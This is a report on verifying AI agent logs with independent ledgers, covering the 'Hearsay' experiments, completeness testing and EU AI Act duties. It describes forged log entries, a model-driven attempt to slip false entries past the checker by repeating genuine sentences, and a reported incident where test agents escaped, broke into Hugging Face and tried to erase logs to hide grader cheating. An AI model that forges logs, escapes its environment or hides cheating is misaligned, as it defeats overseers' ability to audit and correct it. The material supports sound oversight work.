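| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% |

Gemini detected most of the false logs, but it also flagged two in five honest ones. Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 logs are false. At these rates, Gemini would flag about 85 false logs and 375 honest ones. Claude would flag about 49 false logs and 47 honest ones, so about half its warnings would be wrong and it would miss about half the false logs.

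The researchers improved their alteration script until Claude, shown both versions side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time. Readers would probably notice a clumsier forgery more often. Professional investigators might also do better than the human panel, which was made up of twenty volunteers the researchers knew.

Missing entries are harder to detect, because the reader has nothing to examine. When asked directly whether each Aider log was a faithful account, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 incomplete logs and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The invented paragraph was easier to catch. Claude flagged it in all 14 logs, perhaps because the log described a test run but didn't include its output. But when asked only what had happened, Claude quoted the same paragraph as the agent's report every time. An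 investigator with no reason to suspect the log could easily accept the paragraph too.

The models also overstated how much of their evidence had independent support. Claude labeled 87% of the passages it cited as supported by something besides the agent's own words, but a mechanical check found such support for only 69%. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. People agreed with the mechanical check on 82 of 100 sampled passages, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but the gaps are too large to come mainly from errors in the check. Anyone who uses a model to review logs should trace its conclusions to their sources rather than ask it how well supported they are.

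Giving the readers an independent record as well hardly changed how often they named the fault, with the rate moving by two percentage points or less in the main runs. The researchers used an ordinary program to spot alterations and didn't test whether the second record helped readers spot them.

### Comparing the records in both directions

*Hearsay* calls its independent record a *ledger*. A program outside the harness writes it during the run, and another program later compares it with the agent's log. For the clerk's agent, the two records of Monday's reminders might look like this:

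| Ledger | Agent's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 12 to Adams | Invoice 12 to Adams | Match |
| Invoice 14 to Brown | Invoice 41 to Brown | Rewrite |
| Invoice 15 to Cole | No entry | Omission |
| No entry | Invoice 16 to Davis | Fabrication |

The program first goes through the ledger and looks for each entry in the log, which reveals that Cole's email is missing. It then goes through the log and looks for each entry in the ledger, which reveals that nothing supports the email to Davis. If L is the set of entries in the ledger and A is the set in the agent's log, the two checks compute:

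L − A = entries that the log omits

A − L = entries that someone fabricated or rewrote

Brown's email appears in both results because the true entry is missing from the log and the false one is missing from the ledger. A pair like this suggests a rewrite, but an omission and an unrelated fabrication would produce the same results. The two checks correspond to auditors' tests for completeness and occurrence. The first alone would miss the invented email to Davis, and the second alone would miss the omitted one to Cole.

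In the experiments, the entries were the model's replies, the arguments of its tool calls, and the tool results the harness sent back to it. Each of the five log formats needed its own rule of 15 to 26 lines of code to divide the log into entries. An entry matches only if its text appears in a single ledger row, ignoring differences in spacing or character codes. If an entry could match text from several rows, someone could assemble a false sentence from genuine fragments.

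Some unmatched entries are harmless. For example, a harness may write its own error messages into the log, and these never pass through the model. The program therefore exempts certain entries based on their position or their relation to other entries, never on their wording, because a forger could copy exempt wording.

The ledger also keeps a copy of the log file as the harness writes it, so any later change to the file shows up directly. The two-way comparison is for logs that were already wrong when the harness wrote them.

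### Why the ledger needs both model traffic and process results

Every harness has to contact the model and act on its surroundings, and the ledger's recorder observes it at both points. A proxy logs every request to the model and every reply. The recorder also logs each process that starts and each file that changes on the machine.

Model traffic alone isn't enough to check the log, because the harness supplies part of that traffic. Suppose the mail provider rejects Brown's reminder, but the harness returns a success result to the model and logs the email as sent. The log and the traffic now match, but both are wrong. Only a record from the mail provider, or from something that observed the sending, would reveal the failure.

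The researchers built a harness that did this with software tests. When a test failed, the harness reported a pass to both the model and the log. This happened in 11 of 14 runs; in the other three, the test never failed. The ledger also contained each process's *exit code*, the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. Comparing the exit codes with the log exposed the false result in all 11 runs and raised no false alarms in 14 unmodified runs.

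An incomplete second record can even mislead. In two of these runs, the agent never fixed the fault. Claude reported this correctly when it had only the agent's log, but when it also had the ledger, whose model traffic repeated the false result, Claude said the agent had fixed the fault. An auditor should therefore check how each entry got into the independent record and not count an entry as confirmation if the harness supplied it.

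Process results aren't enough either, because they leave out the model's replies and the calls that SWE-agent refused. An exit code shows that a test failed, but not what the test printed.

### How many alterations the comparison found

The comparison detected all 28 falsified Aider logs, none of which the hash chain had caught. The researchers then tried the comparison on altered logs from other runs. The program read each log without access to the original version, as it would in a real audit.

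| Test | Alterations found | Unaltered logs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| New runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115 with the first exemption list, 1 with the final list |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, three harnesses, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| The other two harnesses, same fixed rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

In the first test, the program found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, it also flagged 37 honest logs, or about a third. The researchers added more exemptions after seeing the logs, which reduced the false alarms to one, so that figure is not a fair estimate for new data. The 37 is a better guide to what a developer might see when first using the method on an unfamiliar log format.

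SWE-agent accounted for 27 of the 37. Most had the same harmless cause. The harness logs the result of the last tool call, but the run ends before the harness sends that result to the model, so it never appears in the model traffic. The researchers had allowed for this with one harness but hadn't realized that two others did the same.

In the second test, the researchers fixed the rules and exemptions before the runs, so they could not have fitted them to the resulting data. The program found 19 of 19 fabrications, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It also reported omissions in 15 of the 84 unaltered logs, correctly, because SWE-agent had lost tool calls. Although there were no false alarms in the 84 logs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. That estimate assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't entirely, since they shared fourteen tasks.

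A program can avoid false alarms simply because its checks are too loose. To rule this out, the researchers had the program compare 199 unaltered logs with the ledger of a different run, and it flagged every one.

One error the program missed was a rewritten final tool result, which the exemptions excluded from checking. For the clerk's agent, that result could well be the confirmation of the last email, so an exemption that is harmless for debugging might matter in an audit. The program also missed two fabrications in parts of the log it doesn't read, such as the user's prompt, and three that repeated text already in the ledger.

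#### A gap and its repair

The researchers also tested the comparison against an attacker who knew how it worked, by giving a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger entries. They asked the model to add one false entry to each of 100 logs without detection, in two rounds of 50. It failed in all 65 attempts that used new text. It succeeded in all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same log, because the program checked only whether the sentence appeared in the ledger, not how many times.

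In the reminder example, a log could list Adams's email twice, and both entries would match the one real email. A stricter version of the program lets each ledger entry confirm only one log entry, except for tool results that a harness stores twice. The researchers fixed an error in this version between the rounds, and it then caught all 50 attempts in the second round, although they had told the attacking model about the change. It also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from Cline, neither of which the original program had flagged. If each email has a unique message ID, a program can count repeated entries without this problem.

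### Copies held by model providers and other services

The ledger is convincing only if the company can't rewrite it. In the experiments, whoever owned the ledger's database could have removed its protections. A dishonest company (level 5) could therefore change both the agent's log and the ledger so that they matched.

The model provider may have copies of the model calls that the company can't change. For the 84 runs with fixed rules, the researchers retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls. Each matched the ledger's copy byte for byte, and comparing the logs with the provider's copies instead of the ledger's led to the same findings in every run. An auditor with the provider's copies could do the model-traffic part of the comparison without trusting the company's ledger.

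Such copies may not always be available. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316, or about 73% together. Both harnesses stream their requests, unlike the other three. Every returned copy matched the ledger, but because some were missing, an auditor can't treat a missing copy as proof that no call took place. The researchers also tested only one provider and retrieved its copies within 24 hours. A company that expects to need the copies in a dispute should find out how long the provider keeps them, and the auditor should get them directly from the provider so that the company can't leave any out.

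A model provider's copy has the same weakness as other model traffic. If the harness passes the model a false result saying that Brown's email went out, that result enters the provider's records too. To check what the agent did, the auditor needs records from the service where each action took effect. The mail provider can supply message IDs and recipients, a bank can supply payments, and a code host can supply file changes. An agent that uses all three services needs three comparisons. An email that an attacker sent through a different mail provider would still be missing from the auditor's records unless the agent's traffic had also been forced through a recording proxy.

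### Cost and limits

A ledger has to hold about 1.08 times as much data as the logs it checks. The ledger in the experiments held 2.78 times as much, mainly because two harnesses rewrote their whole log file at every step and the recorder saved each version. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The recorder and the check for omissions together are about 230 lines of code, not counting the rules for each log format. Maintaining those rules may be the larger burden, since any update to a harness could change its log format and cause false alarms.

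The independent recorder wasn't perfect. In one run, millions of unusual characters crashed both of its writing programs, and the researchers had to rebuild that run's ledger from files on disk. In the early runs, the harness had access to a database login that would have let it add false ledger entries, though none of the harnesses did so. The researchers gave the harness a separate login for the fixed-rule tests and confined it to a network whose only way out was the proxy. The check for omissions skips tool calls with fewer than 20 characters of text, and a command that deletes a folder can be that short, though the ledger's list of processes would still include the command.

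The study's scope is also narrow. All five harnesses run coding agents, no task lasted more than seven minutes, and one team operated everything. The researchers made the alterations themselves, and a real attacker might choose different ones. However, they registered 59 predictions before the later experiments, of which 45 held as written, and they reported every one that failed. The results are good evidence that the method works for coding agents, but an agent that sends email and makes payments over several weeks would need records from more services, which would probably produce more harmless mismatches.

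### The records in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct the agents' actions from several organisations' records, which nobody had designed to be compared with each other.

OpenAI had the most detailed records. It says it reviewed the transcripts of the agents' runs, including their reasoning. The agents had also exchanged messages through an internal server that supplied software packages. After an earlier incident, OpenAI had preserved that server's storage before rebuilding it, which is good practice because rebuilding can erase local records. Responders later preserved files that the agents had left in someone's account at an outside storage service.

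| Record | Who held it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of the agents' runs | OpenAI | What the agents tried to do, and their stated reasons |
| Messages and files on the package server | OpenAI | What the agents told one another |
| Files in the outside storage account | The storage service, then also OpenAI | Credentials and data that the agents had collected |
| Evidence from the affected systems | Hugging Face | What happened on those systems |

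Infosecurity Magazine reports that METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many agents used the same credential for the package server, so its access records alone would probably not show which agent wrote a given message. The investigators would need the transcripts to identify the author. The agents had also gained administrator access to the server, which makes its records weaker evidence than records they could not access.

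#### What was missing

Hugging Face apparently had an incomplete view of the agents' activity. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, said in an interview that the intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over five days. According to Kuan, Hugging Face's report says reconstructing them by hand was impractical and only some of the agent logs were retrievable. This is a second-hand account from someone who plans to sell a log-witnessing service, and he didn't specify which logs were missing. Investigators could in principle use OpenAI's transcripts to fill such gaps, and use the evidence on Hugging Face's systems to check whether the transcripts were accurate.

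OpenAI also found that models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, mainly to hide cheating from the automated graders. It reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. But OpenAI wouldn't have observed a successful attempt that left no trace. Comparing the transcripts with records from Hugging Face or the storage service would be a better test.

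#### How investigators connected the two cases

For several days, the two companies investigated separately. OpenAI's account gives this sequence:

1. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion.
2. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intrusion had affected its data.
3. On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alarm about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test but saw no connection to Hugging Face.
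4. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the outside storage account and contacted Hugging Face again.
5. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It also reported that the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account had come up in its investigation.

Two different attackers can steal the same credential, so the matching credentials alone didn't show that both companies were investigating the same event. The server name and the storage account made a coincidence much less likely. This comparison was simpler than the one in *Hearsay*. It showed that the event was the same, but it couldn't show whether either company's records were complete.

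The match also came a week after the intrusion ended. Nobody was routinely comparing the agents' transcripts with outside records, so it depended on responders finding the right files after an unrelated alarm. Shared identifiers, such as the message IDs of the clerk's emails, would make such matches faster.

#### How independent the evidence was

In an ordinary dispute, the model provider's copy of the model traffic can serve as a check on the company that runs the agent. Here OpenAI was both the provider and the company running the agents that had caused the harm, so its copies were not independent. This made the evidence from Hugging Face and the storage service more valuable.

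Outside experts reduced the problem but did not remove it. OpenAI (2026) stated that advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike were helping it check its understanding of what the models did in both companies' networks. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face said it also had support from outside forensic specialists. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's chronology runs from 20 April to 20 July, so their review did not cover most of that period.

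The two companies' accounts agree on the agents' purpose. OpenAI concluded that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. An outside record of actions can fit or conflict with a stated motive, but the direct evidence of the agents' reasons was in the transcripts, which OpenAI held.

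Claims that something did not happen depend most on who kept the records. OpenAI reports finding no evidence that the agents affected the storage service beyond the one account. That conclusion depends on the records OpenAI could search, and the storage service is better placed to check it. The agents also used a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and Modal itself confirmed that they hadn't compromised its platform. Modal has a reputation to protect, but it could check its own systems, whereas OpenAI could see only what its agents had sent and received.

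## How to test that a log is complete

Comparing a log with an independent record after an incident shows which actions the log missed in that run. A developer can make the same comparison before deploying the agent, using actions chosen in advance, to measure how often the log misses one.

### A claim that can fail a test

For the clerk's agent, "every action is logged" might be restated as a testable claim: "Whenever version 3 of the harness sends a message, opens a file or receives an approval, the log records the event within ten seconds, with its target, a fingerprint of the content and the result." One email without such a record would disprove the claim.

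Nian and colleagues define two metrics for such tests in *Auditable Agents*. The *action coverage rate* (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log at all:

ACR = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

*Record fidelity* (RF) measures how much of each logged action an auditor could reconstruct. It is an average over the actions that appear in the log:

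RF = average of (needed fields in the log ÷ fields needed)

Suppose the agent takes ten actions in one run, and an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each of them.

| Action | Times taken | Times logged | Needed fields in each record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 4 | 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Send a reminder with the email tool | 3 | 3 | 2 of 4 |
| Receive the clerk's approval | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
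| Send a text message | 1 | 0 | None |
| Send an email from a script | 1 | 0 | None |

ACR = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8

RF = (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.75

The log is least complete for outgoing messages, which matter most. It contains only three of the five, and those three records lack half their fields. For messages alone, ACR is 0.6 and RF is 0.5, both lower than the overall figures, which look respectable.

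RF can also mislead when quoted without ACR. If the harness stopped logging reminders and approvals altogether, RF would rise to 1, because only the four complete records would remain, but ACR would fall to 0.4. By convention, a run with no relevant actions scores 1 on both metrics, so a test in which the agent does nothing gives a perfect result.

Someone who counted the actions from the log itself would find eight and report full coverage. *Transect* (2026), which describes a software package for reviewing long agent evaluations, warns that its own coverage figures have this weakness.

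Neither metric falls if the log lists an email to Davis that the agent never sent. RF also counts a field that is present even if its value is wrong. A tester should therefore count invented and incorrect entries separately.

Nian and colleagues apply similar metrics to the phases of a run, such as retries, approvals and handovers to another agent. One metric is the share of phases that an auditor can identify from the log, and another is the amount of activity in the missing phases. Both are useful because a log with 90% of the phases could be missing one step or a thousand. But if the log has no approval phase, an auditor may not know whether nobody gave approval or the harness failed to record it. Markers at the start and end of each phase would help the auditor tell which happened.

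Their scale for integrity runs from 0 to 3:

- 0: nothing reveals a change to the records.
- 1: the log is append-only.
- 2: a hash chain links the records.
- 3: the records carry digital signatures, individually or in batches.

The scale doesn't account for who holds the signing key. A signed log scores 3 even if the key is in the harness's memory, where a level 3 attacker can reach it. Signing an old log also raises its score, but the signature can't show that nobody changed the log before it was signed.

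### A test with known actions

Nian and colleagues let each organization set its own thresholds for these metrics and offer no guidance on choosing them. For emails and payments, a developer should probably aim for full coverage and investigate every miss. A test could proceed as follows:

1. *List the classes of effect.* The list should start from what the agent's permissions allow, because a list of tools leaves out what a script or a forgotten code path can do. The email agent's classes include emails from the email tool, emails from scripts, text messages, file changes and tasks given to other agents. Refused calls belong on the list too, since they should leave a record even though they have no effect.
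2. *Seed known actions.* Each test action gets a unique marker, such as a recipient address that appears only once.
3. *Keep a reference record outside the system.* A test mail server can accept every message and keep a copy that the harness can't change. A kernel recorder can do the same for file changes. The tester should first send some known actions directly to these recorders to check that they work.
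4. *Repeat the actions under different conditions.* These are normal inputs, simulated prompt injection, and faults in the logger.
5. *Compare in both directions.* An effect without a record is a miss. A record without an effect may be an invention or an attempt that failed.
6. *Report misses by class and condition,* with the number of trials for each.

For most trials, a short program can replace the model and return a fixed tool call, so that the model's side of the test is the same every time. The program can also simulate a prompt injection without any attack text by requesting whatever a misled model would, such as an email to an unknown address. The harness receives the same kind of call from the program as it would from a model, so the trial tests the log rather than the model's resistance to attack.

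Some trials still need the real model, because the form of its reply can determine whether the harness logs a call. In the *Hearsay* runs with GPT-5.5, SWE-agent logged 375 of 412 tool calls, an ACR of about 0.91. Trials using a stand-in program that sent one valid call at a time would have revealed no missing log entries.

Reporting coverage separately for each class of action prevents common actions from hiding gaps in the logging of rare ones. Suppose a test includes 990 file reads, all logged, and ten emails sent by scripts, none of them logged. Overall coverage is 99%, but coverage of emails sent by scripts is zero.

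### Breaking the logger on purpose

The fault tests check whether the harness follows the developer's rule for logging failures. For a fail-closed harness that stores an intent record before each email, the results should look like this:

| Fault | Correct result | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The collector stops for ten minutes | Records wait on the local disk and arrive later, with no gaps in their numbers | The mail server has an email whose record never arrives |
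| The log's disk is full | The harness sends no more emails and raises an alert | The harness sends an email without storing an intent record |
| The harness crashes | Every email that left has at least an intent record | The mail server has an email with no intent record |

A fail-open harness will lose some records by design, so the tester should check that it reports how many it lost and that an alert about the loss reaches someone.

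Crash tests can easily miss a fault because of timing. Suppose the harness takes 500 milliseconds to handle an email, and for 5 of those milliseconds the email has been sent but the log has no record of it. A crash at a random moment has a 1% chance of falling in that gap. After 300 random crashes, there is still about a 5% chance that none has hit the gap. Stopping the harness deliberately at each step is more reliable: before and after it stores the intent record, after it sends the email, and before it stores the outcome.

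Stopping the process doesn't simulate a power cut, so a log that has to withstand power cuts needs a separate test.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose a test of one class finds no misses. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%. For 300 trials:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

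If 300 trials produce no misses, the 95% upper bound on the log's miss rate is about 1%, because a log with a higher miss rate would produce at least one miss in more than 95% of such tests. A single miss in 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. When there are no misses, the bound is approximately 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of trials, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials.

A miss rate of 1% may be too high for an audit log. If the agent emails forty reminders a month, about five a year would go unrecorded.

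The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 300 emails come from ten runs of thirty emails each, and the likely fault is a wrong setting that disables logging for a whole run. The test then contains only about ten independent trials, and the upper bound is 26%. *Transect* warns that its 95% intervals for simple proportions don't guarantee 95% coverage for claims about a run or a family of evaluations. Restarting the harness between trials helps, and so does varying the tools, message lengths and time between messages.

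The bound applies only to the tested version and to inputs like those in the test. If every seeded email was short and in plain English, the bound may not hold for long emails with unusual characters. Updates can also reintroduce old faults, as happened with Copilot Studio, so the test should be repeated after each change to the harness, the model or the logging settings.

### An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random

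Suppose one input in 100,000 causes the harness to lose its record. A test of 300 random inputs has a 0.3% chance of including such an input. But an attacker who discovers one can use it every time, so the miss rate for that attacker's emails is 100%. Similarly, a user could trigger the defect in Microsoft 365 Copilot at will.

A tester can look for inputs that make the logger miss a record by starting with those that have caused faults in other loggers, such as several tool calls in one reply, a rejected argument, a retry after a timeout, text that the logger can't encode, and a burst of harmless records before the important one. Someone who knows the logger's code should choose further cases, since a real attacker may know it too. If none of these causes a miss, the developer can be more confident in the logger, but can't express that confidence as a percentage, because nobody knows what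 share of possible attacks the tester thought of.

### Searching the code for unlogged paths

*Static analysis* examines a program's code without running it. To look for logging gaps, an analyser could list every operation that sends data, changes a file or starts a program, then check whether every code path to each operation passes through the recorder. This could find a nightly job that calls the mail library directly, even if no test triggered that job.

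Nian and colleagues list predicting such gaps from code as an open research problem. The static analyser they used, described in *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026), looks for security flaws instead. It treats a tool's inputs and the model's output as untrusted, follows them through the code, and warns if they reach a dangerous operation without a safety check. It also looks for exposed passwords and excessive permissions.

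Agent Audit found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms in a benchmark of 22 samples that the researchers built. But it follows data only within one function and mainly analyses Python. A search for unlogged paths would have to follow calls between functions, because a tool and the recorder are usually in different functions.

#### The 617 findings

Nian and colleagues report that Agent Audit produced 617 security findings in six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. It rated 269 of them critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. About 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

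None of these findings directly measures missing log records. Nian and colleagues use them as indirect evidence, arguing that a project with basic security flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. This argument has some merit, since an attacker who can run commands through a tool may be able to edit the log. But a tool can accept dangerous input and still log every call, so the number 617 is weak evidence about completeness.

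Many of the findings may also be harmless. Nian and colleagues scanned OpenClaw, another agent, with a later version of the tool and got 680 findings, of which automatic triage classified 615 (90%) as likely false positives. *AgentLens* (2026), which presents a competing method, reports that Agent Audit identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a platform for building agents. It also notes that a flaw found in code may be impossible to trigger in an actual run.

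If the analyser reports a path that might bypass the log, the tester can check it with a seeded action, such as sending a marked email along that path and seeing whether the log records it. The analyser may also miss gaps, which is harder to correct. It may overlook extensions that the harness loads while running, or programs that the agent writes itself, so an empty list of findings is weak evidence that no gaps exist.

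### Checking every order of events

A crash test tries only particular moments, but several emails can be in progress at once, and each may be at a different step. Three emails with five possible steps each give 125 combinations, even before crashes are considered. In *model checking*, a program explores every state that a simplified description of the system can reach, including all of these combinations that can occur.

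To test the recording protocol with a model checker, the developer would describe its state by whether each email's intent record is on disk, whether the email has been sent, and whether the harness is running. The checker would then search for a state in which an email has been sent but its intent record is not on disk. If the harness only queues the record in memory before sending, the checker would find a failure in three steps: the harness queues the record, sends the email, and crashes. If the harness waits until the record is on disk, as the write-ahead invariant requires, the checker should find no such state.

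A clean result from model checking covers every order of events in the description, which no number of crash tests can do. However, the description may differ from the real code, and the disk may report that it has stored a record when it hasn't. Model checking also covers only the paths in the description, so a forgotten mail function would be missing from both the log and the check. Crash tests and a search of the code are therefore still necessary.

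### Proving that no path avoids the recorder

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* suggests going beyond its minimum conditions to support a claim about every action, for instance by using a gateway that no action can bypass. Proving that no action can bypass the gateway amounts to proving that the recorder is always invoked, which is the first requirement for a reference monitor.

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) consider a system in which separate components plan, authorize, carry out and record an agent's actions. They prove that any execution that breaks the system's guarantees but passes its checks must involve a forged signature, two inputs with the same fingerprint, or a failure in how the company deployed the system.

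An incomplete log belongs to the last group. The proof assumes that for every effect m within a declared boundary, there is a record e such that

the recorder seals e before m takes effect

except with probability ε. This resembles the write-ahead invariant, but the proof takes it as a premise. Forging a signature is so unlikely that ε matters far more. If one effect in a hundred escapes the recorder, stronger cryptography won't improve the guarantee.

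The value of ε depends on how well the company runs the system, so Rhodes and Kang don't derive it mathematically. They reduce the assumption to a simpler one, that only the component that carries out actions holds the credentials for them. A tester can check this by trying to send email with every other password, token and account that the agent can reach. Each attempt should fail. The tester also needs to check the declared boundary, because the proof doesn't cover effects outside it.

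In a prototype on one machine, the system's checks rejected the gateway bypasses and altered records that Rhodes and Kang injected. But the checks read only recorded events. They can reject a recorded email that lacks the gateway's permission, but they cannot check an email that was never recorded. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge this for a write that follows a refusal. If the write goes unrecorded, they treat it as a failure of the completeness assumption, not as a violation the checks can catch. Both researchers work for AlphaBitCore, the company behind the paper, so an independent test would be valuable.

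### The cost of checking first

Recording every action before it happens should not make an agent too slow, according to Nian and colleagues. They cite a test of 1,000 local calls in which Yuan and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for their gateway, AEGIS. In the same test, 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A chart in the AEGIS paper gives slightly different values, but all are far shorter than the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to reply.

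The measured time doesn't explicitly include waiting for a record to reach the disk, so a strict write-ahead recorder might take longer.

The measurement also doesn't show what share of an agent's actions AEGIS records. AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, but these results measure how accurately it classifies the calls that reach it. A completeness test would have to include scripts and direct library calls, which can bypass AEGIS's hook.

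### Recovering evidence after the log is gone

The remaining experiment in *Auditable Agents* tests what an auditor can still learn if the log is missing. It uses a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Each agent in a group has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of the words it chooses. An auditor with a register of the keys can later look for the resulting patterns in the final text and estimate which agent wrote each part.

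In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of tokens (words and word fragments) to the right agent. In a harder test on transcripts with the agents' names removed, it scored only 21.5–24.5% on agent-level attribution, though other methods scored at most 4.2%.

This method could help if the clerk's agent and a collections agent had written a letter together and nobody knew which one added a threat. The patterns are in the text, not in the tool calls, so the method can't show whether anyone sent the letter, who received it or who approved it. It also assumes that every agent honestly applied its key when it wrote the text, so a company can't use it on old emails from ordinary agents.

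None of these three measurements gives an action coverage rate for a working agent. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully audited any one system, and that all three sets of evidence come from tools they built. They examined only open-source projects, so the results may not apply to commercial products.

### DEMM-Bench

*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether the records of a decision are good enough to answer questions about it, such as who acted, on whose authority and under which policy, and exactly what the agent did. Its 64 synthetic cases combine eight kinds of evidence with eight conditions. One condition leaves the evidence complete, and the other seven remove or alter something, such as the policy, the chain of delegation or the approver's identity.

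Only the eight complete cases contain enough evidence. Solozobov compared several rules for deciding whether a case does:

| Rule for accepting the evidence | Cases accepted | Wrongly accepted, as a share of all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| A trace exists | 56 | 75% |
| A record with a valid format exists | 56 | 75% |
| A ledger or similar protected record exists | 40 | 50% |
| Four standard kinds of document all exist | 8 | 0% |
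| A validator for that kind of evidence accepts it | 8 | 0% |
| Solozobov's scorer finds every needed property | 8 | 0% |

Checking only that a trace exists is little better than not checking at all. It is wrong 75% of the time, while accepting every case would be wrong 87.5% of the time. The 75% follows from the design, since six of the eight conditions leave a trace in place while damaging something else, so it doesn't estimate how often real logs fall short.

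The zeros also require careful interpretation. Solozobov's scorer accepted the right eight cases, but so did two simpler rules. Its verdicts on the individual properties were correct only 56% of the time, and only 25% of the time on what action the agent had requested or carried out. The scorer is conservative, which keeps it from accepting bad evidence but doesn't make it good at identifying what is missing. Solozobov wrote the rules that produced the labels, and nobody has yet checked the labels against human judgements or real incidents.

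The main limitation for testing completeness is that every case starts from a known decision. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the underlying method, which likewise assesses only the evidence that has survived. In the ten-action run, the method could reveal that the three reminders lack half their fields, but it would miss the text message because the log contains no sign that the agent sent one.

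## What laws, standards and incentives ask of agent logs

The European Union's AI Act will require some AI systems to keep logs, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the logs are complete. Technical standards may require more, although most of the relevant ones are still drafts.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Under Article 12 of the Act, high-risk AI systems must be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). They must be able to record events that help people identify risks or substantial changes, follow the system's performance after sale, and monitor it in use.

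Articles 19 and 26(6) concern log retention. Article 19 applies to the *provider*, which develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. Article 26(6) applies to the *deployer*, which uses the system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own use could be both. As datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* explains, each must keep the automatically generated logs under its control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, deployers must keep logs for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers.

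These duties depend on what a system is used for, not on whether it is an agent. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices. An agent that only emails payment reminders is probably not high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require it to keep a log. If the same agent also assessed the creditworthiness of individual customers, it would probably be high-risk.

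*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26.

Some high-risk systems may not have to comply even then:

- A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. If public authorities are meant to use it, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
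- The amendment moved machinery to a part of Annex I to which Article 12 doesn't apply.
- For other Annex I products, the European Commission can limit Articles 12 and 19 where existing product law offers at least equal protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

The first exemption could matter most for agents. A company that deploys a high-risk agent in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting Article 12, as long as the company doesn't significantly change the design. But agents change often, and a new model or set of tools might well count as a significant change.

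### Article 12 doesn't say who writes the records

Article 12 requires automatic recording but doesn't specify which program must do it. An in-process log could therefore satisfy it, even if an attacker who runs code with the harness's permissions (level 3) could rewrite the file. The article also doesn't mention tamper evidence or comparison with another record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about a system.

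*Record-keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, finds no specific guidance in it on what data to log. The one exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

It seems reasonable to read Article 12 as implying completeness, because a log must provide traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A log that regularly missed outgoing emails, for example, would trace an email agent poorly. But this reading doesn't set a level of completeness that a company could test its log against.

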